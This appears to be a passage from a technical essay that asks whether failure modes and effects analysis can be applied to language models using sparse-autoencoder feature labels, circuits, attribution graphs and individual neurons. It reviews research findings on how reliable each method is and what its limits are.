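Even a clear error could lie outside the model, because the autoencoder computes the feature's activation and the model runs without the autoencoder. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) point out in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that features are learned approximations of a model, whereas neurons are parts of it. If Sonnet registers a bug and the encoder misses it, the fault is in the measuring instrument rather than the model. In the gas tank, this would be like a technician's handheld gauge reading low while sensor A is correct.

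### How accurate the labels are

Templeton and colleagues worked out the function of the code error feature by hand. Nobody can do that for millions of features, so language models write most of the labels. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes one pipeline for this. A program first records where each feature activates in 10 million tokens of text. A language model then receives 40 short excerpts with the activating tokens marked and writes a description of the feature. Labelling a million features this way cost about $200.

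A second language model tests the label, usually in one of three ways:

- In detection, it reads the label and decides which of a set of excerpts activate the feature.
- In fuzzing, it decides whether the marked tokens in an excerpt are the ones that activate the feature.
- In simulation, it predicts the activation on every token, and the score is the correlation with the real values.

Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with human judgements of 81 labels. Fuzzing agreed with them most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. They also tested labels by intervention, activating a feature artificially and checking whether its label described what the model wrote. Some features can be understood only by their effect on the output. One caused the model to produce words about reputation, although no simple description covered the inputs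 that activated it. The function column for such a feature should describe its effect.

A typical fault in feature labels is being too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The label "stop" gets a high simulation score, even though it also covers many sentences that do not activate the feature. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" that was labelled just "belt". The label fitted existing text well, but new sentences about belts did not activate the feature. Other labels are wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) examines a feature labelled as third-person singular verbs that actually responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

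An analyst using any of these labels would mistakenly record every ordinary mention of a belt as a "stays silent" failure.

Part of the problem comes from the choice of examples. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on a feature's strongest activations were concise and good at ruling out unrelated text, but they missed many of the weaker activations, and accuracy fell most in the lowest tenths of the range. Labels based on the whole range were more accurate there but could be too vague to be useful. How often a label fails therefore depends on which activations the test includes. A test that uses only the strongest activations can miss these failures completely, and *Case Study* calls such a test circular when the label came from the same examples.

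Templeton and colleagues saw the same decline in Sonnet. Strong activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature were nearly all references to the bridge, while weak ones included other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. The researchers suggested that weak activations may represent low confidence or a related idea, that the dictionary may be imperfect, that features may interfere with one another, or that the label may be slightly wrong. Only some of these would be failures of the feature. They were not very worried, since the strongest activations have the most influence on the output. This is reasonable for explaining typical behaviour, but FMEA also covers rare cases in which a weak activation changes the answer.

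Tian and colleagues found a way to study features' failures to activate on relevant text without relying on labels. They gave a language model 15 excerpts that activate a feature, asked it for ten new texts of the same kind, and measured how many activated the feature. They applied this to a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new texts does not explain these failures, since human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real excerpts.

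About 6% of well-labelled features often fail to activate when they apparently should. The true share could be higher, because the researchers had to exclude nearly four-fifths of the features they sampled, including rare ones and those that depend on a long context. Larger dictionaries also had lower average sensitivity, between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million features compared with between 0.92 and 0.94 for those with 65,000.

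A high score on a fuzzing test is poor evidence that a feature's label is right if the test can be passed without reading the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2. The program that prepared the excerpts had usually cropped them so that the strongest activation fell on the middle token. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked reached an accuracy of 0.979 on Chen's reconstruction of the marks. The language models that read the labels reached 0.838, and Chen saw no sign that they were exploiting the shortcut.

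Chen then removed the shortcut by sampling excerpts at random from ordinary text. Across 49 features, one scoring model's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 on average when it was given the correct labels, and at 0.013 when the labels were shuffled. The labels therefore contain information about the activations, but a correlation of 0.331 corresponds to only about 11% of the variation.

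Scores for individual features also change from one test to the next. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports that average scores were fairly stable, but the ten best-scoring features in one random draw of examples overlapped with the ten best in another draw about as much as expected by chance. This held for three of the four scoring methods tested. An analyst could report that a dictionary's labels are good on average, but would struggle to say which rows of the worksheet to trust.

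Labelling methods are improving. *SAGE* (2025) uses an AI agent that proposes several labels for a feature and tests each one. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) draws examples from every quarter of the activation range and includes harder tests in which a similar feature is active but the labelled one is not. These methods should make it easier to recognise when a feature activates when it shouldn't or fails to activate when it should, at least when the input is a clear example of the concept.

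The strength of an activation is harder to judge. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) describes it as not well understood, and by default records only whether a feature is active. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) scores labels on how well a language model can use them to predict which texts activate a feature strongly and which weakly. An analyst can learn from this what strength is usual, but not whether it is correct. Sensor A's reading could be compared with the actual pressure, but "code error" has no measurable quantity to compare an activation with, so an analyst could identify a wrong strength only by working backwards from a wrong answer.

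## Circuits and attribution graphs

To trace sensor A's failure beyond the sensor, the analyst had to know how the parts of the gas tank were connected. Similarly, tracing a failure through a neural network requires knowing which features influence which others, and a list of features doesn't include that information.

A circuit is a set of connected units that together carry out an identifiable computation. Some researchers look for circuits among a network's own attention heads and MLPs. Others replace the MLPs with learned features and trace the connections between these features.

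### Finding and checking a circuit

A common test case is a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which a language model should complete with "Mary". To find the heads and MLPs responsible, researchers use activation patching, a form of ablation that replaces a unit's activation with its value from a second prompt. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three runs this takes. The researcher runs the model on the original prompt and saves every activation, then runs it on a corrupted prompt that lacks the crucial information. In the third run, the researcher moves one unit's activation from one prompt to the other. The unit is necessary if a corrupted value spoils the answer to the original prompt, and sufficient if an original value restores the answer on the corrupted prompt.

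Path patching changes only what one unit passes to one other unit, so it tests a single connection. A program called ACDC automates the search. It works backwards from the output, patches each connection in turn, and deletes those whose effect falls below a threshold. Because this requires a separate run for every connection, later methods estimate the effects instead. Barez and colleagues give the formula for one of them, edge attribution patching:

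effect ≈ ∂*M*/∂**h** · (**h** − **h**′)

Here *M* measures how strongly the model's output favors the right answer, and **h** and **h**′ are the activations that pass along the connection on the original and corrupted prompts. The derivative gives the change in *M* for a small change in **h**. Multiplying it by the full difference between **h** and **h**′ assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change, which is often only roughly true. This approximation makes it possible to score every connection in the model with two forward runs and one backward run.

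Researchers then check whether the circuit reproduces the behaviour by itself. They hold every connection outside it at the corrupted value and let only the circuit respond to the original prompt. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) uses the example of verb agreement, where "The book on the table" takes a singular verb and "The books on the table" a plural one. Let *M* be the probability of a singular verb minus that of a plural one. Suppose that changing "books" to "book" moves *M* from −0.6 to 0.6 in the full model, but only from −0.6 to 0.3 when the circuit works alone. The circuit's faithfulness is 0.9 / 1.2, or 0.75.

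Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, so an FMEA of the circuit alone would miss whatever produces the rest. Some tests also overstate a circuit's accuracy. Many researchers keep all the outgoing connections of every unit in the circuit, including those outside the circuit. Makou and colleagues found that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the circuit's own connections. A high score on the looser test is therefore weak evidence that the circuit diagram shows the right connections.

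### Building an attribution graph

Attention heads and MLPs are also large units that each do many unrelated jobs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic therefore developed attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). An attribution graph shows which features influenced which other features, and the output, on a single prompt.

The features come from a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder covers a single MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. If **a**ₖ stands for the activations of the features at layer *k*, the predicted MLP output at layer *l* is

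**ŷ**ₗ = Σₖ≤ₗ *D*ₖₗ **a**ₖ

where the matrix *D*ₖₗ holds what each feature at layer *k* adds at layer *l*. Training works much as it does for a sparse autoencoder.

Letting features write to many layers shortens the paths in attribution graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features at the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but the original model may amplify the signal step by step. If so, the graph has merged several components into one, and an analyst would not see a failure halfway along the chain.

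The replacement model is the original model with the transcoder's predictions substituted for all the MLP outputs. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a small research model with 18 layers, using a transcoder with 10 million features. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. They tested only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate is probably higher on ordinary text.

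A model that disagrees with the original half the time would not reliably explain any particular answer, so the researchers correct it for the prompt they are studying. At each layer and token, they add the difference between the true MLP output and the predicted one. They also freeze the attention patterns (the weights each head gives to earlier tokens) and the factors that rescale the residual stream. The resulting local replacement model matches the original's output exactly. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, the match holds only for that prompt, because the corrections differ from one prompt to the next.

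The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs or interpretation. Sometimes they dominate the graph. For a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The model refused, but Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had activated the features behind the refusal.

Freezing the attention patterns makes the direct influence of one feature on another proportional to its activation. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* has the value

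*A*ₛₜ = *a*ₛ *w*ₛₜ

where *a*ₛ is the source's activation and *w*ₛₜ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The target's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. For example, suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 4 from a "Texas" feature, 3 from a "say a capital" feature and −1 from an error node, and activates when its input exceeds 5. Its input is 6, so it is active. Without the Texas feature its input would be 2, and it would be silent. An FMEA analyst needs exactly this kind of calculation to get from a local effect to the next level.

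The attribution graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. A pruning program therefore scores each node by its influence on the output along all direct and indirect paths, then removes the nodes with the least influence. With the usual settings, this cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and lowers the explained share of behaviour by about 20%. The pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers group related features by hand into "supernodes". *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate the grouping.

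Because the graph describes a substitute for the model, the researchers test it by changing features in the original model. They made one graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features mostly unchanged, as the graph predicted. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model output "Sacramento".

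Across many pairs of features, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence shown in the graph and the measured effect of ablating the earlier feature. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after an intervention but much worse many layers later, as errors accumulated. They kept attention patterns fixed during these interventions, so the tests could not detect effects caused by changes in attention.

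Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. (This Lindsey is not the author of NASA's guideline.) They estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes.

### A worksheet row for an invented answer

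One of those successes provides nearly all of an FMEA row. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin, an obscure name, plays. Haiku produced an apology for finding no record of such a person. In the graph, the apology came from "can't answer" features, which received input from features that are active whenever a user is talking to the assistant. This suggests that declining to answer is the default. "Unknown name" features also contributed to the apology.

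On the Michael Jordan prompt, Haiku answered "Basketball". The "can't answer" features were weak or inactive, and the graph showed "known answer" and "known entity" features inhibiting them. To test this, the researchers activated the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt, and Haiku named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed the same features on the Jordan prompt, Haiku sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical".

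Haiku failed when asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named a famous paper on image classification that Karpathy did not write. Several of the known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. Suppressing them strengthened the "can't answer" features and eventually made Haiku decline to answer.

| Worksheet column | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
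| Component | Known-answer features, as a group | Researchers grouped them by hand |
| Function | Suppress the "can't answer" features when the model knows the answer | Inferred from the graphs; interventions on the Batkin and Jordan prompts support it |
| Failure mode | Active when the model does not know the answer | Activity observed; inferred that it is an error |
| Mechanism and cause | A familiar name activates the group | Inferred |
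| Local effect | Group sends an inhibiting signal | Observed in the graph |
| Next-level effect | "Can't answer" and "unknown name" features stay weak | Shown by intervention |
| Ultimate effect | Model attributes a paper to the wrong author | Shown by intervention: suppressing the group led to a refusal |
| Detection | Look up the paper's authors | None found inside the model |
| Compensation | "Unknown name" features might trigger a refusal | Doubtful: activating them on the Jordan prompt did not |

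The effect columns are the best supported, which is unusual for a neural network. An analyst could add a second row for the opposite failure mode, in which the group stays inactive although the model has learned the answer. The hedging replies about Michael Jordan give some evidence of this failure's effect.

But as with the code error feature, the experiments used much stronger changes than an ordinary misfire would produce. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues took the fact that they needed such strong changes as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism, so other parts of the network might have contributed to the wrong answer.

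The function entry is more debatable. Haiku did have information about Karpathy, so the group worked correctly if its function is to detect familiar people. The fault is then that nothing checks whether the model has learned the particular fact. If the group's function is to detect questions that the model can answer, the group failed. The graph is the same under both definitions, but the choice determines whether the fix is to repair the group or to add a component that performs the missing check.

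### How far the graph resembles a wiring diagram

An attribution graph is like a record of the current in each wire of a circuit during one run, leaving out wires that carried none. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues compare their method to the way neuroscientists produce a "wiring diagram" of the brain, but an engineer's wiring diagram shows every connection, whether or not it carries current.

Ordinary attribution graphs include only active features, so they can omit safeguards, which do little until something goes wrong. A diagram of gas flow on a normal day would likewise leave out the tank's relief valve, because no gas passes through it. In the Jordan prompt, the "can't answer" features were suppressed, and Ameisen and colleagues could find them only by comparing prompts with known and unknown names. This method works when analysts already suspect what to compare, but it is less help in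 listing safeguards nobody has thought of.

The graph is also most accurate for the activations that occurred on the prompt, which the local replacement model matches exactly. Ameisen and colleagues compare this model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. FMEA requires predicting what would happen if one of those activations had been different, and the graph can only estimate this. The gas tank diagram, by contrast, was equally valid for a working sensor and a faulty one.

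Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues are cautious about using the method in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They say that finding no problem would be only very modest evidence that a model isn't dangerous, because they could easily have missed one.

### Circuits for the same task

Wu and colleagues tested whether one circuit can describe a whole task, which might overcome the limits of a single graph. They collected 1,000 prompts for the same task in several sentence templates and found a circuit for each prompt. For verb agreement in the smallest GPT-2, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. Since people can phrase a task in countless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for it. Training models to use fewer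 connections did not solve the problem.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in the Mary and John task and partly explained it. In GPT-2, the circuits split into two clusters according to whether the recipient's name came first or second. The same attention head moved the right name to the output in both clusters, but it used different signals to find it. When the recipient came second, earlier heads marked the name as the second item in a pair. When it came first, the head relied on more general cues about sentence structure. In Pythia-160M, another small language model, the circuits formed smaller clusters that depended on the prompt's wording instead.

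Makou and colleagues got a more reassuring result when they varied only how common the words were. In their copying task, the input contains a sequence such as A B C D and later A B C, and the model must produce D. They extracted 75 circuits across five Pythia models, and the circuits for common and rare words looked different. But a core of connections shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model, and connections found with rare words also helped with common ones. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow two separate rules, which the tests distinguished.

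These findings are compatible because rarer words seem to leave the computation mostly unchanged, while a new sentence structure can change it. An analyst would therefore need separate rows for different sentence structures but perhaps not for different vocabulary. It is harder to tell whether two different-looking circuits are the same mechanism when nobody has tested each one on the other's prompts.

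Feature graphs also share some parts across prompts. According to *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), the most important features for a concept such as toxicity recurred 6 to 21 times as often as a randomly chosen feature. This is evidence of a common core, but a random feature is a low baseline, since a feature could recur many times as often and still be absent from most of the graphs.

### Choosing the component

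A node in an attribution graph stands for one feature at one token of one prompt. It is therefore an event rather than a part, and an FMEA would have to list the feature instead. The feature stays the same from prompt to prompt, as long as the analyst keeps the same transcoder. However, features are often too specialised. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with the word "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them. If a feature that is active on only some of these prompts fails, the analyst cannot say that the model has lost its ability to produce the word.

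A circuit's function, such as "name the person who received the bottle", is much easier to state, and users can tell when it fails. But the circuit's parts may not be specific to it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found circuits for six tasks in five models. When they built the circuits from attention heads and MLPs, the parts common to at least half of a task's prompts made up a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit. Yet disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit, because most of the parts were ones that every task needed.

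By contrast, circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their tasks, but few of the neurons recurred across prompts. Preliminary results for sparse-autoencoder features in one model, Gemma 2 2B, were similar. Li and Subramani suggest thinking of a circuit as a "fuzzy" subgraph that varies with the input.

With a family of circuits, the analyst would handle this variation by giving each cluster of prompts its own row. The Mary and John task in GPT-2 would have two rows, one for each order of names. This is practical for a narrow task with known formats. For a chatbot, the analyst would know only the clusters found in the prompts tried so far, and a new kind of prompt could add another row.

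Listing features as the components and families of circuits at the next level up is probably the most workable arrangement. It would resemble the combined approach that the Department of Defense allows for complex systems, with features in place of hardware items and circuit families in place of functions. The known-answer row already mixes the levels in this way, since its component is a group of features. Although the list of features could be finite, the list of families could not, so the analyst would not know which of a feature's effects were missing.

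### Connections that do not depend on the prompt

Families would be unnecessary if the connections between features were fixed. Part of every connection is the same on all prompts. When a feature writes to the residual stream and a later feature at the same token reads from it directly, the strength of that path depends only on the transcoder's weights. Ameisen and colleagues call this strength a virtual weight, and it equals the dot product of what the source feature writes at the layers in between and the direction that the target feature reads.

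Virtual weights exist between almost all pairs of features, including many that are never active together. The researchers call these meaningless connections interference. To filter them out, they multiply the virtual weight *V*ₛₜ by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

*V*ₛₜ × E[*a*ₛ*a*ₜ] / E[*a*ₜ]

E is the average over a large sample of text. Connections between features that never occur together drop to zero, and many of those that remain make sense. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues started from a general feature for harmful requests and used this measure to find earlier features for particular kinds of harm and later features involved in refusing.

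The filter also removes some of the connections that a safety analyst would most want. If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so their connection also scores zero. This would happen to the connection between the known-answer features and the "can't answer" features if the suppression were complete. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the method handles inhibition badly. The filter could also discard a connection that matters only on some unusual prompt, since the averages come from ordinary text.

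Prompt-independent connections work best in arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the connections between these features were interpretable. For example, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 fed others that promoted answers ending in 5. Because the researchers could check every sum, they could state each feature's function on the task exactly, so an analyst could fill in the function column without guessing. But when the researchers had only examples from ordinary text, they mistook a "6 plus 9" feature for one that detected any sum ending in 5.

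### Explaining attention

Freezing the attention patterns leaves a large gap in the graphs. For example, after a text mentions "Aunt Sally", a model can predict "Sally" the next time "Aunt" appears. The graph shows information passing from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but not why the model attended to that word. In another case, Haiku had to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options. The graph showed that it picked option B because a feature marked B as correct, but not how it recognised 1945 as the right year. If a head attends to the wrong word, the graph treats that mistake as fixed and doesn't show its cause, so an analyst has no row for the cause in the FMEA table.

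An attention score depends on two tokens, the one receiving information and the one that may supply it, so an explanation has to use pairs of features. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) derives a coefficient for each pair that measures how much the two features together raise or lower a head's attention. Researchers can calculate these coefficients in advance, so the same values would apply to every prompt. But a million features form a trillion ordered pairs for each head, and the work does not yet fully explain attention.

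*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) adds explanations of attention patterns to attribution graphs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for the relevant query and key directions without a trained dictionary. However, *DifFRACT* (2026), which extends circuit tracing to an image generator, still treats attention patterns as constants and leaves explaining them to future work.

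Changing the model may reduce the problem. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes GPT-2 attend to fewer tokens. After this training, explaining 90% of the influence between features across ten attribution graphs required 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer attention heads. The method helps only developers willing to deploy the retrained model.

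Franco and colleagues' method starts with attention. It splits the input to each attention head into simple signals and finds those whose removal would stop the head from attending to a given token. It works on the original model, in a single run, without a transcoder. Using automatic labels, they judged 63% of the signals interpretable in GPT-2, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B, the largest of the three. The method does not trace what made an MLP produce a signal, but attribution graphs do. An analyst using both methods to follow a failure would have to join a diagram of heads and signals to one of features.

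## The network's own neurons and weights

A list of neurons depends only on the network under analysis, whereas a list of features depends on how somebody trained the sparse autoencoder or transcoder, which is a separate network. Qwen3-8B, an open language model from Alibaba with about 8 billion weights, has 36 layers with 12,288 neurons each, so any two analysts would list the same 442,368 neurons.

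It is practical to run an experiment on every neuron. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a website, reports the results of raising and then lowering each neuron's output in Qwen3-8B while asking the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. It claimed to be a smallpox virus when the output of neuron 271 in layer 7 was raised. The changes were drastic, at 0.5 to 1.25 times the typical size of the whole residual stream, and the experiment used only one prompt. The resulting table lists an effect for every neuron but doesn't identify any neuron's function.

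The list is valid for only one trained network. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared five copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starting weights and found that only 1–5% of the neurons consistently activated on the same inputs as a neuron in another copy. An analyst would have to fill in the function column again for each copy. Until recently, most researchers doubted that anyone could fill it in for even one copy, but in 2026 several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

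### Neurons with two signs

Most current language models use a gated neuron, which has two lists of input weights, **g** and **u**:

*a* = SiLU(**g** · **x**) × (**u** · **x**)

SiLU(*z*) = *z* / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is close to *z* when *z* is large and positive, and close to zero when *z* is large and negative, so the first factor works as a gate. If **g** · **x** is 4, the gate is open, and values of 2 and −2 for **u** · **x** give activations of about 7.9 and −7.9. If **g** · **x** is −4, the same two values give activations of about 0.1 in size.

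Because a neuron's output weights **w** are fixed, its positive and negative activations push the residual stream in opposite directions. Researchers call the two signs "poles" and often describe them separately. An analyst could likewise give each neuron two rows in the FMEA table, one for each pole.

An analyst can then calculate the local effect of a misfire exactly. If the activation is 3 too high, the neuron adds 3**w** too much to the residual stream. This calculation needs no caveat about reconstruction error, unlike the same calculation for a learned feature.

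### Circuits of about a hundred neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether circuits made of neurons have to be larger than circuits made of learned features. They used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and the verb-agreement task. For each of four sentence templates, they used 300 pairs of prompts to estimate each neuron's influence on the choice of verb. They kept the neurons with the highest estimates, held all the others at their average activation, and tested the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs.

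Besides faithfulness, they measured completeness, the share of the behaviour that survives when the circuit is disabled and the rest of the network is left running. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. Completeness is more relevant to FMEA, because a high score means the list is missing something that can do the same job.

Both scores were nearly perfect with about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's 458,752 neurons, or about one in 2,300. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller for the same accuracy.

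Earlier comparisons had favoured learned features partly because researchers used the wrong baseline, the MLP's output, in which the output weights have already mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before this mixing, which made their circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest that the network's activation function, because it acts on each neuron separately, makes training more likely to align meaningful quantities with single neurons. This does not apply to the individual numbers in the MLP's output. A better way of estimating influence closed the remaining gap between neurons and learned features.

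The test replaced only MLP neurons and let attention run normally, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism. The connections were also harder to reduce than the neurons. In a stricter test, Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 most influential neurons and removed individual connections between them. Keeping about a tenth of the candidate connections gave a faithfulness of just over 80%. An analyst tracing failure effects would therefore have many connections to follow, even with a short list of neurons.

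For a multi-step task, the researchers used the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues had studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In Llama, the search returned 257 influential neurons. The researchers picked 23 whose automatic descriptions looked meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match those in Haiku, although the model and the method were different. Multiplying a group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's answer as expected for every group except "state".

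The findings on one neuron in the "say a capital" group are almost enough to fill in a worksheet row. Across 50 such questions, the researchers scaled its activation to between zero and twice its normal value, and in most cases they could change the answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". An ordinary misfire might produce changes of this size, whereas researchers often need to clamp learned features at several times their maximum. The row could list the function as favouring the capital over the state, the failure mode as activation that is too weak or too strong, and the effect as the model naming the state.

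The other rows would be less tidy, because one "say Austin" neuron is described as "words ending in 'un'" and one "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston. The researchers also left 234 of the 257 neurons out of the diagram. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### The argument that neurons have one main job

A small circuit shows that a few neurons matter for one task, but not what else those neurons do. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the more general claim that most neurons have a single main job. Cammarata presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were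 not yet understood.

Earlier results were very different. As Cammarata recounts, Anthropic researchers in 2023 scored neurons in a small one-layer model from 0 to 14 for interpretability, and the median neuron got 0 because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. That same year, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

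Cammarata attributes the earlier failures to poor tools and old architectures rather than to superposition. Much of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier used in much of the early work. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. If a shortage of neurons forced networks to pack unrelated concepts together, the smallest versions should have had the most mixed neurons. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts. For example, a smaller version had one neuron for all cars, while a larger version had several for different kinds of car.

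The essay also re-examines the example that introduced many researchers to superposition, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. The original interpretation was that later neurons would recover the car from that combination. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now reports that no later neuron uses the combination, and knows of no other published example. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay, Cammarata also found that the neuron described as polysemantic for cat faces and car fronts detects a V shape common to both.

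Much of the remaining mixture comes from what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which during training a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself" as well, which does not contain "iy". An analyst who knew this history would understand why the neuron responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself", but would still not know whether activating on an unrelated word containing "iy" is a failure or the neuron's original function.

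Even on Cammarata's figures, many rows would be blank. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons with two poles each, so 2–4% of its poles would be between 65,000 and 130,000 blank rows.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between Cammarata's and the older view. Linsefors expects networks to compress features by overlapping them in the residual stream, where space is scarcer, but not in the neurons, because overlap everywhere would create too much interference. If this is right, a neuron could have a single clear function and still misfire because of interference in its input. The worksheet would then list neurons as components with clear functions, and interference under "mechanism".

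### Predicting when a neuron activates

In November 2026, Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire published a technical companion to the essay. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every run raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This makes it more reasonable to describe a neuron by its strong activations, although a weak activation can be decisive for a rare token without changing the average loss much.

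To find out what the strong activations do, the researchers traced what drove a neuron in different contexts and which later neurons used its output. They then grouped the contexts in which the neuron worked the same way into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Others had a few, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. Modes would suit a worksheet well because an analyst could list each one as a separate function of the same component.

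AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote a description of each. Using only the description, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a more demanding test, the researchers ablated a neuron and put back activations predicted from its description, token by token. For strong activations, this reversed 73% of the damage they considered reversible. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

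The 95% figure gives a safety analyst limited reassurance, because a description that accurate can still produce many false predictions when the neuron rarely activates. Suppose a neuron activates strongly on one passage in 1,000, and predictions are wrong 5% of the time whether or not it activates. Among 100,000 passages, the description would correctly identify 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but would wrongly predict activation on 4,995 others. In a worksheet, each of those 4,995 would look like a "stays silent" failure. Random text also makes the comparison easy, since it is rarely close to the neuron's topic. The 73% result is stronger evidence, because it depends on how strongly the neuron activates and how that affects the output.

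### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron that activates on unrelated inputs may still have the same effect on a model's output each time. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore examined what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

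One example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. It promotes the word "John" whether the answer is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automatic description, based on when the neuron activates, does not mention the name. The neuron is polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but it has a single effect on the output.

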